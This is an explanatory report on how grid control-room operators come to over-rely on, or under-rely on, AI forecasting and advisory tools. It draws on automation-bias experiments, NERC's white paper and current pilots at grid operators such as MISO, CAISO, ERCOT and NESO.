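# Operator over-reliance on trusted AI in power grid control rooms

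## What grid operators watch and where AI tools fit in

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power plants to the local networks that serve homes and businesses. Operators run it around the clock from control rooms, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) programs to forecast demand or sunshine, sort alarms, or suggest what to do about an overloaded line. Over-reliance means depending on such a tool more than its reliability in the present situation warrants. Typically, an operator dismisses a correct meter reading or correct information from a phone call because a tool that is usually right shows something else. That mistake can damage equipment, lead to load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest), or cause a cascading blackout, where each failure overloads the next piece of equipment.

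### A shift in the control room

In much of North America, an independent system operator directs the grid across a region, while the companies that own the lines open and close the switches from their own control rooms. These operators include the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), PJM Interconnection in the eastern United States, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). The National Energy System Operator (NESO) does a similar job in Great Britain. According to *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026), MISO's grid covers 15 states and Manitoba, with 79,000 miles of transmission line and about 2,000 generating units. Grids this large can't be observed directly, so everything an operator knows about them comes from an instrument, a program or another person.

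A shift often lasts twelve hours. At a large system operator, a shift supervisor runs the room, one operator keeps generation matched to demand, one or more watch the transmission network, and others handle equipment outages and power schedules with neighbouring regions. A small transmission company may have only two people on at night. The engineers who maintain the network models mostly work office hours, so the night crew may have to judge a doubtful number with help available only by phone.

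Operators have to keep frequency, voltage and line flows within limits. Frequency is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe, and it is practically the same everywhere on an interconnected system. It falls when demand exceeds generation. Automatic controls on power plants correct small deviations within seconds, and if frequency drops far enough (to about 59.5 hertz in the eastern United States), relays automatically start disconnecting customers. Operators prepare for shortfalls by keeping enough plants and batteries in reserve that can raise their output at short notice.

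Voltage is more local. Operators usually hold it within about 5 percent of its nominal value, and if it falls too far, it can collapse across a region in minutes or less. Many of the limits on line flows exist because a conductor that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags towards whatever is beneath it. This takes some minutes, so a line commonly has a normal rating and a higher emergency rating that it can bear for a set time.

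Some limits are especially important because a breach could start a cascade of outages. The standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability rules for the bulk power system, allow operators at most 30 minutes to get back within these limits. The remedy, often redispatch, takes up much of that time. Redispatch means changing the output of power plants to relieve a line or restore a safety margin. A plant that can raise its output by 10 megawatts a minute needs 20 minutes to deliver another 200 megawatts, so operators have only 10 minutes to notice the problem, accept that it is real and phone in the change.

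### One measurement on its way to the screen

At a substation, instrument transformers scale a high-voltage line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle, and a meter or relay uses them to compute the power flowing on the line. A small computer called the remote terminal unit collects this value and many others, including whether each circuit breaker is open or closed, and sends them to the control centre every few seconds. The system that collects this data and carries commands back to the switches is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

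At the control centre, the number enters the energy management system (EMS), the software that displays SCADA data and runs network analysis. The EMS raises an alarm if the flow exceeds the line's limits. If the link to the substation has failed, the display may keep showing the last good value, normally marked as old by a flag or a change of colour.

Raw measurements never quite agree. The meter at one end of a line may read 412 megawatts and the meter at the other end 395, when losses could account for only 4. Every few minutes or faster, a program called the state estimator combines the measurements with the topology (which lines, transformers and switches are in service and how they connect) to find the voltages and flows that best fit all the data. For this line, it might settle on 409 and 405. The difference between a measurement and its estimated value is called the residual, and a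 large residual suggests a bad meter or a wrong switch position in the model. The estimator also estimates flows that are not metered.

The result feeds contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of one more line, transformer or generator at a time and lists what would overload. Suppose two parallel lines carry 600 megawatts each, and each can carry 1,000 in an emergency. Both are within their limits. But if losing one line would shift 70 percent of its flow to the other, the other would carry 600 + 0.7 × 600 = 1,020 megawatts, and the operator may have to redispatch before anything fails. Operators therefore regularly act on problems that meters can't detect, and they trusted calculations to identify them long before AI tools were available.

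Each step depends on the one before it. If the model shows a line in service when it is out, the estimator fits the measurements to the wrong network, and contingency analysis tests that wrong network too. An AI tool that takes its inputs from SCADA or the estimator will have the same error, so its agreement with the EMS display does little to confirm that the display is right.

Bad inputs can also last a long time. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous data going into the program that dispatches power plants and sets prices, and that some problems could go undetected for over six months. A wrong price matters much less than an overloaded line, but bad data in this program could also affect the instructions it sends to plants.

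### Evidence from outside the chain

Some information reaches the control room from outside this chain. Neighboring grid operators call about flows and trips they see on their own systems. Plant staff call when a unit trips or cannot reach its scheduled output. A field crew in a substation can see whether a switch is open. Weather services report wind, lightning and cloud as they arrive. Some instruments may also bypass SCADA, such as a stand-alone frequency meter, the revenue meters that record energy for billing, or phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings many times a second.

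These sources vary a good deal in how independent they are. A phasor unit may use the same instrument transformers as the SCADA meter, and so share their faults. A neighbour's screen may show data that the first control room sent. A crew member looking at the switch depends on none of this equipment or data, so their phone call is unusually good evidence, even though it comes without a graph and probably interrupts other work.

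### Forecasting, the routine use

Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote, has advanced furthest in forecasting. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by Marot, Bessa and colleagues, reports the work of a group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. The group surveyed 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. Using a literature review and a questionnaire, it then picked five uses based on their maturity and the sector's interest: renewable energy forecasting, alarm management, congestion management, visual inspection of equipment, and dynamic security assessment (checking whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance). The survey predates most of the language-model tools that operators are now trying.

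NESO, the grid operator in Great Britain, uses AI daily to forecast solar power. Most solar panels there are small, and NESO has no live meter on them, so its control room relies on an estimate. Quartz Solar, a tool from the non-profit Open Climate Fix, uses satellite, weather and past generation data. It helps the control room decide how much reserve to buy, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). The service is fully operational and runs on two machine-learning models, one of which covers the next six hours, according to NESO's *PV Nowcasting*.

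The accuracy figures come from the developer. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* claims that the tool is 2.8 times as accurate as NESO's earlier ones and has halved large errors, while pv magazine reports that it halves forecasting errors in general. Large errors matter more to a control room because the savings come from holding less reserve, which leaves operators with less to cover the gap when the forecast is badly wrong.

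ERCOT has deployed machine-learning forecasts of the charge in its batteries and of the demand from large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The software averages forecasts from seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network supplies another forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging tends to cancel individual errors, but an operator who saw only the average would not know how far apart the seven forecasts were. ERCOT's staff use these forecasts in an in-house web tool for analysing market problems, which is separate from the main operating displays.

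ERCOT's list of potential applications includes a tool that would be more useful for avoiding over-reliance, though it is only an idea so far. It would identify weather in which forecasts of net load (roughly, demand minus wind and solar output) are likely to be wrong, and assess the risk for operators. MISO has done some work in this direction. Campbell names uncertainty as one of the three pillars of MISO's operations risk team, alongside load forecasting and meteorology. Microsoft, MISO's supplier, describes a machine-learning model that it built with MISO to calculate net uncertainty across MISO's older systems.

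Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that among utilities more widely, the established uses of AI are forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first. Inconsistent outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, hold back other uses. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This matters for over-reliance as well as compliance, because a crew that cannot reconstruct a near miss will not find out whether the tool or the meter was wrong.

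### Congestion advice, alarm handling and assistants on trial

Nearly all the other AI tools are pilots, prototypes or plans. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has developed GridOptions to advise on congestion by proposing what to do when a line is, or soon will be, overloaded. In Britain, the roadmap in NESO's *Volta Programme* includes work on optimisation, tests of how robust its dispatch is, and a period of shadowing in the control room. Shadowing normally means that a tool runs beside the operators without steering their decisions. This is a good way to learn when a tool fails, provided someone records where it and the operators disagree.

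MISO's plans are broader and vaguer. *Microsoft works with major US electric grid operator* (Reuters, 2026) reported that MISO announced work with Microsoft in January 2026. The American Public Power Association says one aim is to use AI to "detect, diagnose and respond to grid conditions". "Respond" could mean anything from a suggestion on a screen to an automatic control action. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also paying for tools to support operators in real time, through a programme called the Genesis Mission.

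Alarm handling is an obvious use for AI, because a storm or major fault can set off alarms faster than anyone can read them. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body, has an early-stage application called aLLarMa that anyone can test online. As EPRI (2026) presented it in March, an operator types a question in plain English, such as a request for all voltage alarms, and gets a table, a diagram and an explanation from a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). The design keeps operational data separate from the language model, and EPRI claims that its guardrails eliminate hallucinations, or made-up output. Even if they do, a summary can still leave out a crucial alarm. The 2026 version also suggests basic actions, so the tool is starting to give advice as well as describe the grid.

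CAISO's pilot concerns requests from owners of lines and plants to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Staff have to check a large volume of these requests, since an error in one can cause trouble in real time. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes a language-model assistant called Genie, from the supplier OATI, that would detect anomalies in new requests, identify which transmission paths they affect and recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past events. An operator could ask which requests might limit a given path tomorrow and get an answer that cites its source documents. OATI spent several months listening to more than 200 CAISO staff before tailoring the tool to CAISO's past outages, internal dictionaries and procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The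 citations are a safeguard if operators open them. Recommendations based on past events are likely to work least well on a day unlike any of them. CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot at the end of 2025 (Mainzer, 2025, *California ISO 2025 year in review*).

Research institutes have their own assistants. Germany's Fraunhofer society has built GridCompanion, which runs entirely on the grid operator's own computers and can read from existing applications but not write to them. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports first trials in working grid environments on tasks such as load-flow analysis, but doesn't name the operators. The US laboratory NREL, now called NLR, has been developing a control room assistant called eGridGPT. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) calls for a system that can run on the premises, even on a laptop, because NERC's security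 rules currently allow "no cloud service". ERCOT also lists its limited ability to use cloud computing as one of the obstacles to machine learning.

PJM has been cautious about AI. Its paper *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI's potential would take time to realise. PJM has since deployed a tool called HyperQ, which reviews applications from new power plants that want to connect but has no part in running the grid. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, lists outage planning, better forecasts and operator training among the possible uses, and rules out autonomous operation. Many uses remain on trial partly because testing is slow. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which draws on a survey of 110 experts, concludes that system operators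 need to change how they do research and development to move faster and still test well.

CAISO, PJM and Fraunhofer all leave the final decision to a person. That settles who is responsible, but it protects the grid from the tool's mistakes only if the person notices them.

### Over-reliance and its relatives

Operators can also err through under-reliance, which means ignoring or overriding a tool that is right. An operator who overrides a correct solar forecast may buy unneeded reserve, and one who dismisses a correct overload warning loses the minutes in which redispatch would have worked.

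The definition of over-reliance is difficult mainly because of the words "in the present situation". Suppose a tool is right about whether a line is overloaded in 99 cases out of 100, a separate meter is right in 98 out of 100, and their errors are unrelated. The meter alone is wrong in 0.99 × 0.02 = 1.98 percent of cases, and the tool alone in 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.98 percent. So when the two disagree, the chance that the tool is wrong is 0.98 / (1.98 + 0.98), or about one in three. An operator who ignores the meter because the tool is right 99 percent of the time is using the tool's overall accuracy instead of its accuracy when the two disagree. A one-in-three chance of error is far too high to ignore when a mistake could lead to a cascade.

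Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It is one way people come to over-rely on a tool, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when an assistant suggests raising output at the wrong plant and the operator does it. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a maintenance request arrives with the wrong dates, the assistant does not flag them, and nobody checks. Omission errors are probably harder to catch, since the screen shows no advice for the operator to question.

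The industry has already recognised the risk of over-reliance on AI. Marot and colleagues cite the World Economic Forum's concern that in finance, where AI is already widespread, people rely too much on the technology and human judgement has a shrinking role. In November 2024, NERC raised the same concern about control rooms in a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper calls the problem stovepiping, which means attending to one favoured source and ignoring the others, especially when they conflict. It describes an operator who has come to trust an AI tool and attends only to its data while other signals conflict with it.

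NERC is warning about what could happen. It reports no incident in which an operator stovepiped with an AI tool, and its white paper, unlike a NERC standard, is not binding. Operators can also stovepipe without AI, by relying on a favourite EMS display or a single meter, and control rooms had plenty of both before they used machine learning.

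## Why operators set aside evidence that contradicts a trusted tool

NERC had no incident with an AI tool to analyse, so the best evidence on why people set aside good information comes from outside the power industry, in studies of students running a simulated life-support system, pilots in flight simulators, and radiologists reading scans. The finding that matters a great deal for control rooms is that people who follow a wrong recommendation have quite often looked at the data that contradicts it.

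### Three routes to the same mistake

Suppose an AI tool shows a line carrying 80 percent of its rating, while the substation meter, on another display, correctly reads 105 percent. An operator can still accept the tool's figure for one of three reasons. They may never open the meter's display (not looking). They may read the 105 percent and decide that the meter is faulty (discounting). Or they may glance at the number and come away thinking it agreed with the tool (looking without seeing).

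The line stays overloaded in each case, but the operators would explain it differently afterwards. Someone who didn't look would admit that they hadn't checked. Someone who discounted the meter would give a reason, perhaps a decent one, because meters do fail. Someone who looked at the meter but didn't take in the reading would sincerely report that they had checked and everything was fine.

The kind of evidence probably affects whether an operator doesn't look at it, looks without noticing what it shows, or notices and discounts it. A reading that is several displays away is easy to leave unchecked. A phone call is hard to miss, so an operator who sets it aside usually has to discount it, as operators did before the 2003 blackout in North America. Looking without noticing seems most likely with a display that the operator opens many times a shift and that nearly always shows the same thing.

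*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which the paper associates with negligence, people follow a tool without consulting evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, they follow it despite knowing of evidence against it. The paper calls this epistemic deference, which means giving the tool's output more authority than one's own judgement. Looking without seeing fits neither form well. The operator consulted the evidence, so it is hard to call them negligent, and they don't know what it showed, so they aren't knowingly deferring to the tool. A manager with only these two categories in mind may well treat the error as carelessness and tell the crew to check more, when the crew is already checking.

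Jovchevski and colleagues also would not count an error as automation bias if the operator had an unreasonable workload or no time to verify anything, even if contradicting evidence was available. This distinction is useful in reviewing a near miss. An operator with ten minutes to relieve a line and dozens of alarms to read may follow wrong advice because there was no time to do anything else. In that case, the staffing or the procedure needs fixing.

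Some psychologists explain automation bias as a way of saving effort, in which people rely on the tool's output instead of doing a search that would take time and attention. Others attribute it to overtrust, the belief that the tool is more capable than it is. Work by Skitka and colleagues, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, suggests that each explanation is right under different conditions. When all the relevant data was easy to see, people's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they would follow advice that the data contradicted. When the data was harder to get, this belief mattered much less, and vigilance and effort mattered more.

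Some meters in a control room are on the same screen as the AI tool, and when one of them contradicts the tool, an operator's opinion of the tool may well determine whether they believe the meter. Checking others means opening four displays or phoning a substation, which even a sceptical operator may not bother to do.

### Students who checked and still followed the aid

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments that separate the three routes. Engineering students did a small-scale imitation of control room work. Each student supervised the automatic life-support system of a simulated space capsule, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within range. Occasionally a valve or sensor failed and an alarm came on, and the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order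 the right repair. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so they could never concentrate on the fault alone.

The first experiment had 56 participants, who all trained for a full session, passed a test on the procedures, and came back on another day. Fourteen worked without help, and the other 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. To check a diagnosis, they clicked on two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. For the most complex faults, they also had to try a control action and see what happened. Because every reading needed a click, the researchers could log which readings each participant had checked. They told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

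The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 participants, or 43 percent, followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 people working without the aid identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. Of those 18 participants who followed the aid, 7 had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all of them, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

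The timing suggests that those 11 did not notice the contradiction, rather than noticing it and deciding to believe the aid anyway. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as one would expect of people who find a number that doesn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading while the aid was working properly, so those who missed the error had not been noticeably hastier all along.

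In the second experiment, 88 students used the most automated version of the aid. Because timing is only indirect evidence, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to each other.

Eleven of the 88 participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of the 11 did not open all the necessary readings. Four opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the actual flow was much lower. Only one participant knew what the contradicting readings were and followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Poor memory in general doesn't explain the recall errors, because only 4 of the 77 people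 who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble recalling what they had checked.

A sample of eleven people is enough to show that all three routes exist, but not how common each one is. It also shows that a record of completed checks can't establish that the person took anything in. This is a problem for control rooms, where an audit would normally rely on logs of which displays an operator opened and which boxes they ticked.

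The second experiment also tested whether a person's history with the aid mattered. Half of the participants saw it fail once at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. The table shows how many people followed the wrong diagnosis.

| Experience with the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
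| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single earlier failure cut the errors from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44. The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no significant difference, which Manzey and colleagues had not expected.

The share of people who follow a first wrong diagnosis varies widely between studies. It was 43 percent in the first experiment and 20 percent in the second. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with a similar task, which found 21 and 75 percent. None of these figures alone establishes a general rate of over-reliance.

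### Tools that recommend or carry out an action

The aid in the first experiment came in three versions. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated one also carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them. Although the diagnosis was identical in all three, people with the most automated version took an average of 21 seconds to identify a fault and order the repair, against about 28 seconds with the other two. They seem to have acted sooner because one click would carry out the whole repair. On the most complex faults, they also did less checking and mostly skipped the control action that would have confirmed or ruled out the diagnosis.

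But participants with the most automated version did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often. Five of 14 did, compared with 7 of 14 and 6 of 14 with the other versions. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a difference, and other studies have found one. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots dealt with icing in a simulator. Some had an aid that identified which part of the aircraft was icing up, and others had one that also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when they were right and made them worse when they were wrong, and the harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. The pilots followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Rovira and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2007 in a simulated military command task.

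Wrong advice about what to do is probably more dangerous than wrong information about the state of the system, so TenneT's congestion adviser poses a greater risk than a solar forecast, even if the two were equally accurate. An operator can treat a forecast as one input among several, but a list of proposed switching actions seems to need no further thought.

### Pilots, radiologists and the limits of experience

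Students new to a task might be unusually easy to mislead, so evidence from professionals is valuable. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had pilots handle an engine shutdown in a simulator, using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and that 75 percent of pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. With the paper checklist, 25 percent made the same error.

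The study's abstract doesn't give the number of crews, and percentages in exact quarters could come from groups as small as four, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even without automated advice, 25 percent of crews shut down the wrong engine, and a control room that removed its AI tools would similarly keep some of its errors. Mosier and colleagues concluded that checklists that show the state of the system discourage crews from gathering information, because crews rely on the checklist instead of looking at the system itself. Asking crews to work from memory had a similar effect. This suggests that the problem has to do with how automatic the procedure becomes, whether or not a computer makes it so.

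Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency, the related habit of monitoring automation too little. That might seem to conflict with the finding that one earlier failure made people much more careful. But the two kinds of experience are different. Practice with a tool that works teaches people that it works. In the second life-support experiment, 15 more correct diagnoses made no measurable difference, while one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session did. An operator with five years on a forecasting tool that has never failed badly on their shift may therefore be no better prepared for its first bad failure than someone who started last month. (Training crews on failures is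 one obvious response.)

Job experience has mixed effects. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions. They also cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues that found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. One possible reason is that expertise helps people recognise bad advice and so avoid commission errors, but helps less when the tool gives no advice. A veteran operator who has often seen no alerts when the grid was fine also has more reason than a trainee to assume that no alert means no problem.

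Operators do discount contradictory evidence in the field. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigations found that operators had acted on the system's automated classification of threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

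### From checking every recommendation to pressing the button

NERC's white paper describes how trust in a tool might become habit in a control room. At first, an operator verifies each recommendation before acting on it. As the recommendations keep turning out to be right, the operator verifies less and less, and eventually acts on them without checking.

Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop that would lead operators to set aside contradictory evidence. Good advice raises trust, and people put less effort into checking a tool they trust more. If the tool is reliable, nothing bad happens when they skip a check, so they become more likely to skip the next one. Other researchers call this "learned carelessness". A tool failure starts a stronger loop in the opposite direction. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, trust fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis, and it took about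 20 correct ones to make up for it.

Operators can be strongly tempted to skip checks when a tool is rarely wrong. Suppose a tool makes ten recommendations per shift and is wrong once in 500, and a proper check takes two minutes. An operator who checks everything spends about 17 hours checking for each error they find, and typically works 50 shifts between errors. Throughout those shifts the checks find nothing wrong, so they seem like a waste of time. The temptation grows as the tool becomes more accurate. If it were wrong only once in 5,000 recommendations, the operator would spend about 170 hours per error. Operators may be right to spend less time on checks that matter little, but they have no natural signal for when to stop cutting back.

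The experiments support only part of NERC's account. Over three 40-minute blocks with a reliable aid, participants checked fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. But they kept opening about 93 percent of the necessary ones, with no significant decline. As the table above shows, people were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. On average, participants did not become the operator NERC describes, who only presses the button, within a few hours.

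This could just be a matter of time, since habits in real workplaces develop over months and years, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. Habit may also take a different form from the one NERC describes. Most of the people who followed wrong advice in the first experiment still made all the right clicks. They had kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to the result. If the same thing happens in control rooms, it will be harder to catch than button-pressing, because a supervisor can see whether an operator opens the meter display but not whether they read it.

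People who had seen the aid fail early on went on to check 97 percent of the necessary readings, against 92 percent for those who hadn't. Encouragingly, this difference lasted for the whole session, even as the first group's trust in the aid recovered. Whether the habit would last until the following month is unknown. It might also become less relevant with AI tools, since a supplier can retrain a model, and the new version may fail in situations where the old one worked.

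### Evidence from newer AI systems

Most of these experiments used aids that produced a short diagnosis or instruction from fixed rules, so their findings may not apply to machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

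These results fit both explanations of automation bias, saving effort and trusting too much, and they come from a sample about 30 times as large as that of the larger of the two life-support experiments. Manzey and colleagues found a similar result on effort. Their participants opened 98 percent of the necessary readings when a diagnosis needed only two, and 91 percent when it also needed a control action. In a control room, rejecting a recommendation often takes more effort than accepting it. Accepting may take one click, while rejecting can mean phoning a plant, writing a reason in the log and explaining the decision to the supervisor, so an operator who finds the tool's error may still be tempted to accept the recommendation.

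Unlike grid operators, participants in an annotation task do not answer for a blackout, and they usually have little expertise to set against the AI. The radiologists in the 2023 mammogram study are a better comparison in that respect, and wrong suggestions made them less accurate too. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, also found automation bias in people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart tracing. This weakens the idea that the bias is only a problem for people doing too many things at once, so a calm night shift may offer less protection than one would hope.

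Unlike the older aids, assistants based on language models, such as the ones that CAISO and EPRI are trying out, give reasons in fluent English. This could help operators, who can compare a stated reason with what they know about the grid. It could also make it easier for them to discount contradictory evidence, because an operator who doubts a meter normally has to come up with an explanation for the odd reading, and an assistant can supply one on request. The older experiments cannot show which effect is larger, because the aids they tested did not give reasons.

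### What is known about grid operators

There is very little direct evidence about grid operators. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research institute, has come closest to studying the question in a realistic setting. Its researchers built a neural network that recommends responses to problems found by contingency analysis. They also developed a method for studying how people use it in a real-time grid simulation, though the published pilot had one participant. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes how they measure an expert's trust and workload, collect feedback, and assess the tool's usability.

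A pilot with one participant can be quite useful for developing a tool, because if an experienced operator can't work out what a recommendation refers to, others will probably have the same trouble. The researchers presented the pilot as a source of insights into an early prototype. But a pilot with one person can't show how often operators follow wrong recommendations. Measuring trust alone can't show this either, however many people take part, because trust can change without a matching change in behaviour. In the second life-support experiment, trust recovered after a failure while checking stayed high.

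A Nordic survey published in 2026 had 15 respondents, so one changed answer would move a result by nearly 7 percentage points. Even if the sample were random, a result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way. A survey this small can reveal concerns that researchers had not thought of, but it can't show how widespread they are.

NERC asked 47 survey respondents whether they would know when an AI tool had given them a bad answer. Twenty-five (53 percent) agreed that they would and 22 (47 percent) disagreed. If the respondents were a random sample of the industry, the true share who agree could be anywhere between about 39 and 67 percent, so neither view is rare, but the survey does not show which is more common.

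The 47 percent may be the safer group, because someone who doubts that they would notice a bad answer has a reason to look at other sources. Someone who is sure they would notice has less reason to look, and could be right or wrong. The survey asked people to predict their own performance, but people can't report looking at something without seeing it. If asked, the three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow would presumably have said that they had checked the aid's answer and found it sound.

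No published figure exists for how often grid operators follow wrong advice from an AI tool or reject good advice. Any claim about their tendencies, including that they are too trusting, is an extrapolation.

### The case that under-reliance is the bigger problem

Many people in the industry would say that grid operators are more likely to ignore a good AI tool than to rely on it too much. Operators are cautious by training and personally answerable for what happens on their shift. They have all seen displays freeze and false alarms go off, and a new tool adds to their workload while they get used to it.

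The organisations that promote these tools seem to share the worry that operators trust them too little. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* recommends that system operators consider how best to establish trust in AI tools "to ensure utilisation and therefore business value". PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes scientists' work to increase confidence in AI for grid operations.

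Psychological research on algorithm aversion also supports this. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when it clearly outperforms human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues, who write about the opposite error, acknowledge this and warn against overgeneralised claims that people persistently over-rely on automation. Grid forecasts are likely to provoke this aversion because they are visibly a little wrong every day. If about 20 good results are needed to make up for one failure, as in the life-support experiment, a tool that fails noticeably once in ten times may never regain its users' trust, even if it is the best tool available.

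The life-support experiments can also support using the aid. Across the 19 faults in the first experiment's aided blocks, including the one the aid got wrong, people with the aid ordered the right repair first time in about 98 percent of cases, compared with about 91 percent for people without it. Over-reliance caused some errors in the aided group, but the unaided group still made more. If all errors count equally, and people had kept following wrong advice at the same rate, the aid would have been worth using until it was wrong about one time in five.

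Operators have far more chances to under-rely on an accurate tool than to over-rely on it, because most of its recommendations are correct. If a tool is right 990 times out of 1,000, an operator who rejects 5 percent of its correct recommendations and accepts half of its wrong ones will wrongly reject about 50 and wrongly accept 5. Under-reliance is then about ten times as common, even though the operator is ten times as likely to err when the tool is wrong as when it is right.

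These are good arguments, and the last one suggests that under-reliance is probably the more common fault in most control rooms today, especially as nearly all the tools other than forecasts are still on trial. But an error's frequency is a poor guide to the damage it does. Unneeded reserve costs money, whereas a missed overload can start a cascade. If following wrong advice did ten times as much damage as an ordinary misdiagnosis, the life-support aid would stop being worthwhile once it was wrong about one time in 50.

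That reply works well for solar forecasts but not for a tool that warns of overloads. Neither trusting nor doubting such a tool is a safe default, because an operator who ignores a correct warning leaves the line just as overloaded as one who believes a false all-clear.

The evidence that grid operators under-rely on AI is also no better than the evidence that they over-rely on it. AEMO's advice and PNNL's research aims show that these organisations want people to use the tools, but they don't show what operators do. AEMO's advice could also backfire, because a campaign to build trust in a tool raises trust both when the tool is right and when it is wrong, unless operators also learn to tell the difference.

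The same operator can ignore a new congestion adviser and rely too heavily on a forecast they have used for years, so it makes little sense to class operators as trusting or sceptical people. They can also make both errors with one tool, rejecting it in its first months and no longer questioning it in its third year. Checking more is not the same as under-reliance. The students who had seen the aid fail checked a little more than the others and caught more of its errors, without taking significantly longer.

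### From the laboratory to the control room

The mechanisms found in the laboratory very likely operate in control rooms too, since they have appeared in students, pilots and doctors, with both simple aids and AI. The percentages are less certain to apply, because some differences between control rooms and the experiments raise the error rate and others lower it.

Operators have some advantages over the students in the simulated space capsule. They know their grid far better than a student can know the capsule after a day or two of training. They are also accountable for the consequences, which is one of the factors that affect automation bias, according to the review by Parasuraman and Manzey. And they work in crews, so a colleague can question a decision. The review's finding on teams is a reason not to count on that, though, and a second opinion adds little if both people are looking at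 the same tool.

Other differences make the real job harder. The students knew they were in an experiment, had just been warned that the aid could fail, and met its first failure within hours. An operator may go months without a serious failure, and then face one at four in the morning. Workload and time pressure also matter, and both are high during a storm.

The most important difference between the life-support simulation and a control room may be the quality of the contradicting evidence. In the simulation, the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and only one of the 88 students knowingly discounted them. Grid data is rarely so clear. Two meters on the same line routinely disagree by several megawatts, links to substations fail, and a caller may be describing another line or an earlier state of the grid. Operators regularly dismiss odd readings, and they are usually right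 to, because a bad sensor is a more common cause than a bad model of the whole network. Discounting is therefore likely to account for a much larger share of errors in control rooms than it did among the students. Telling operators to check more also helps least with these errors, because they have already seen the evidence and have a plausible reason not to believe it.

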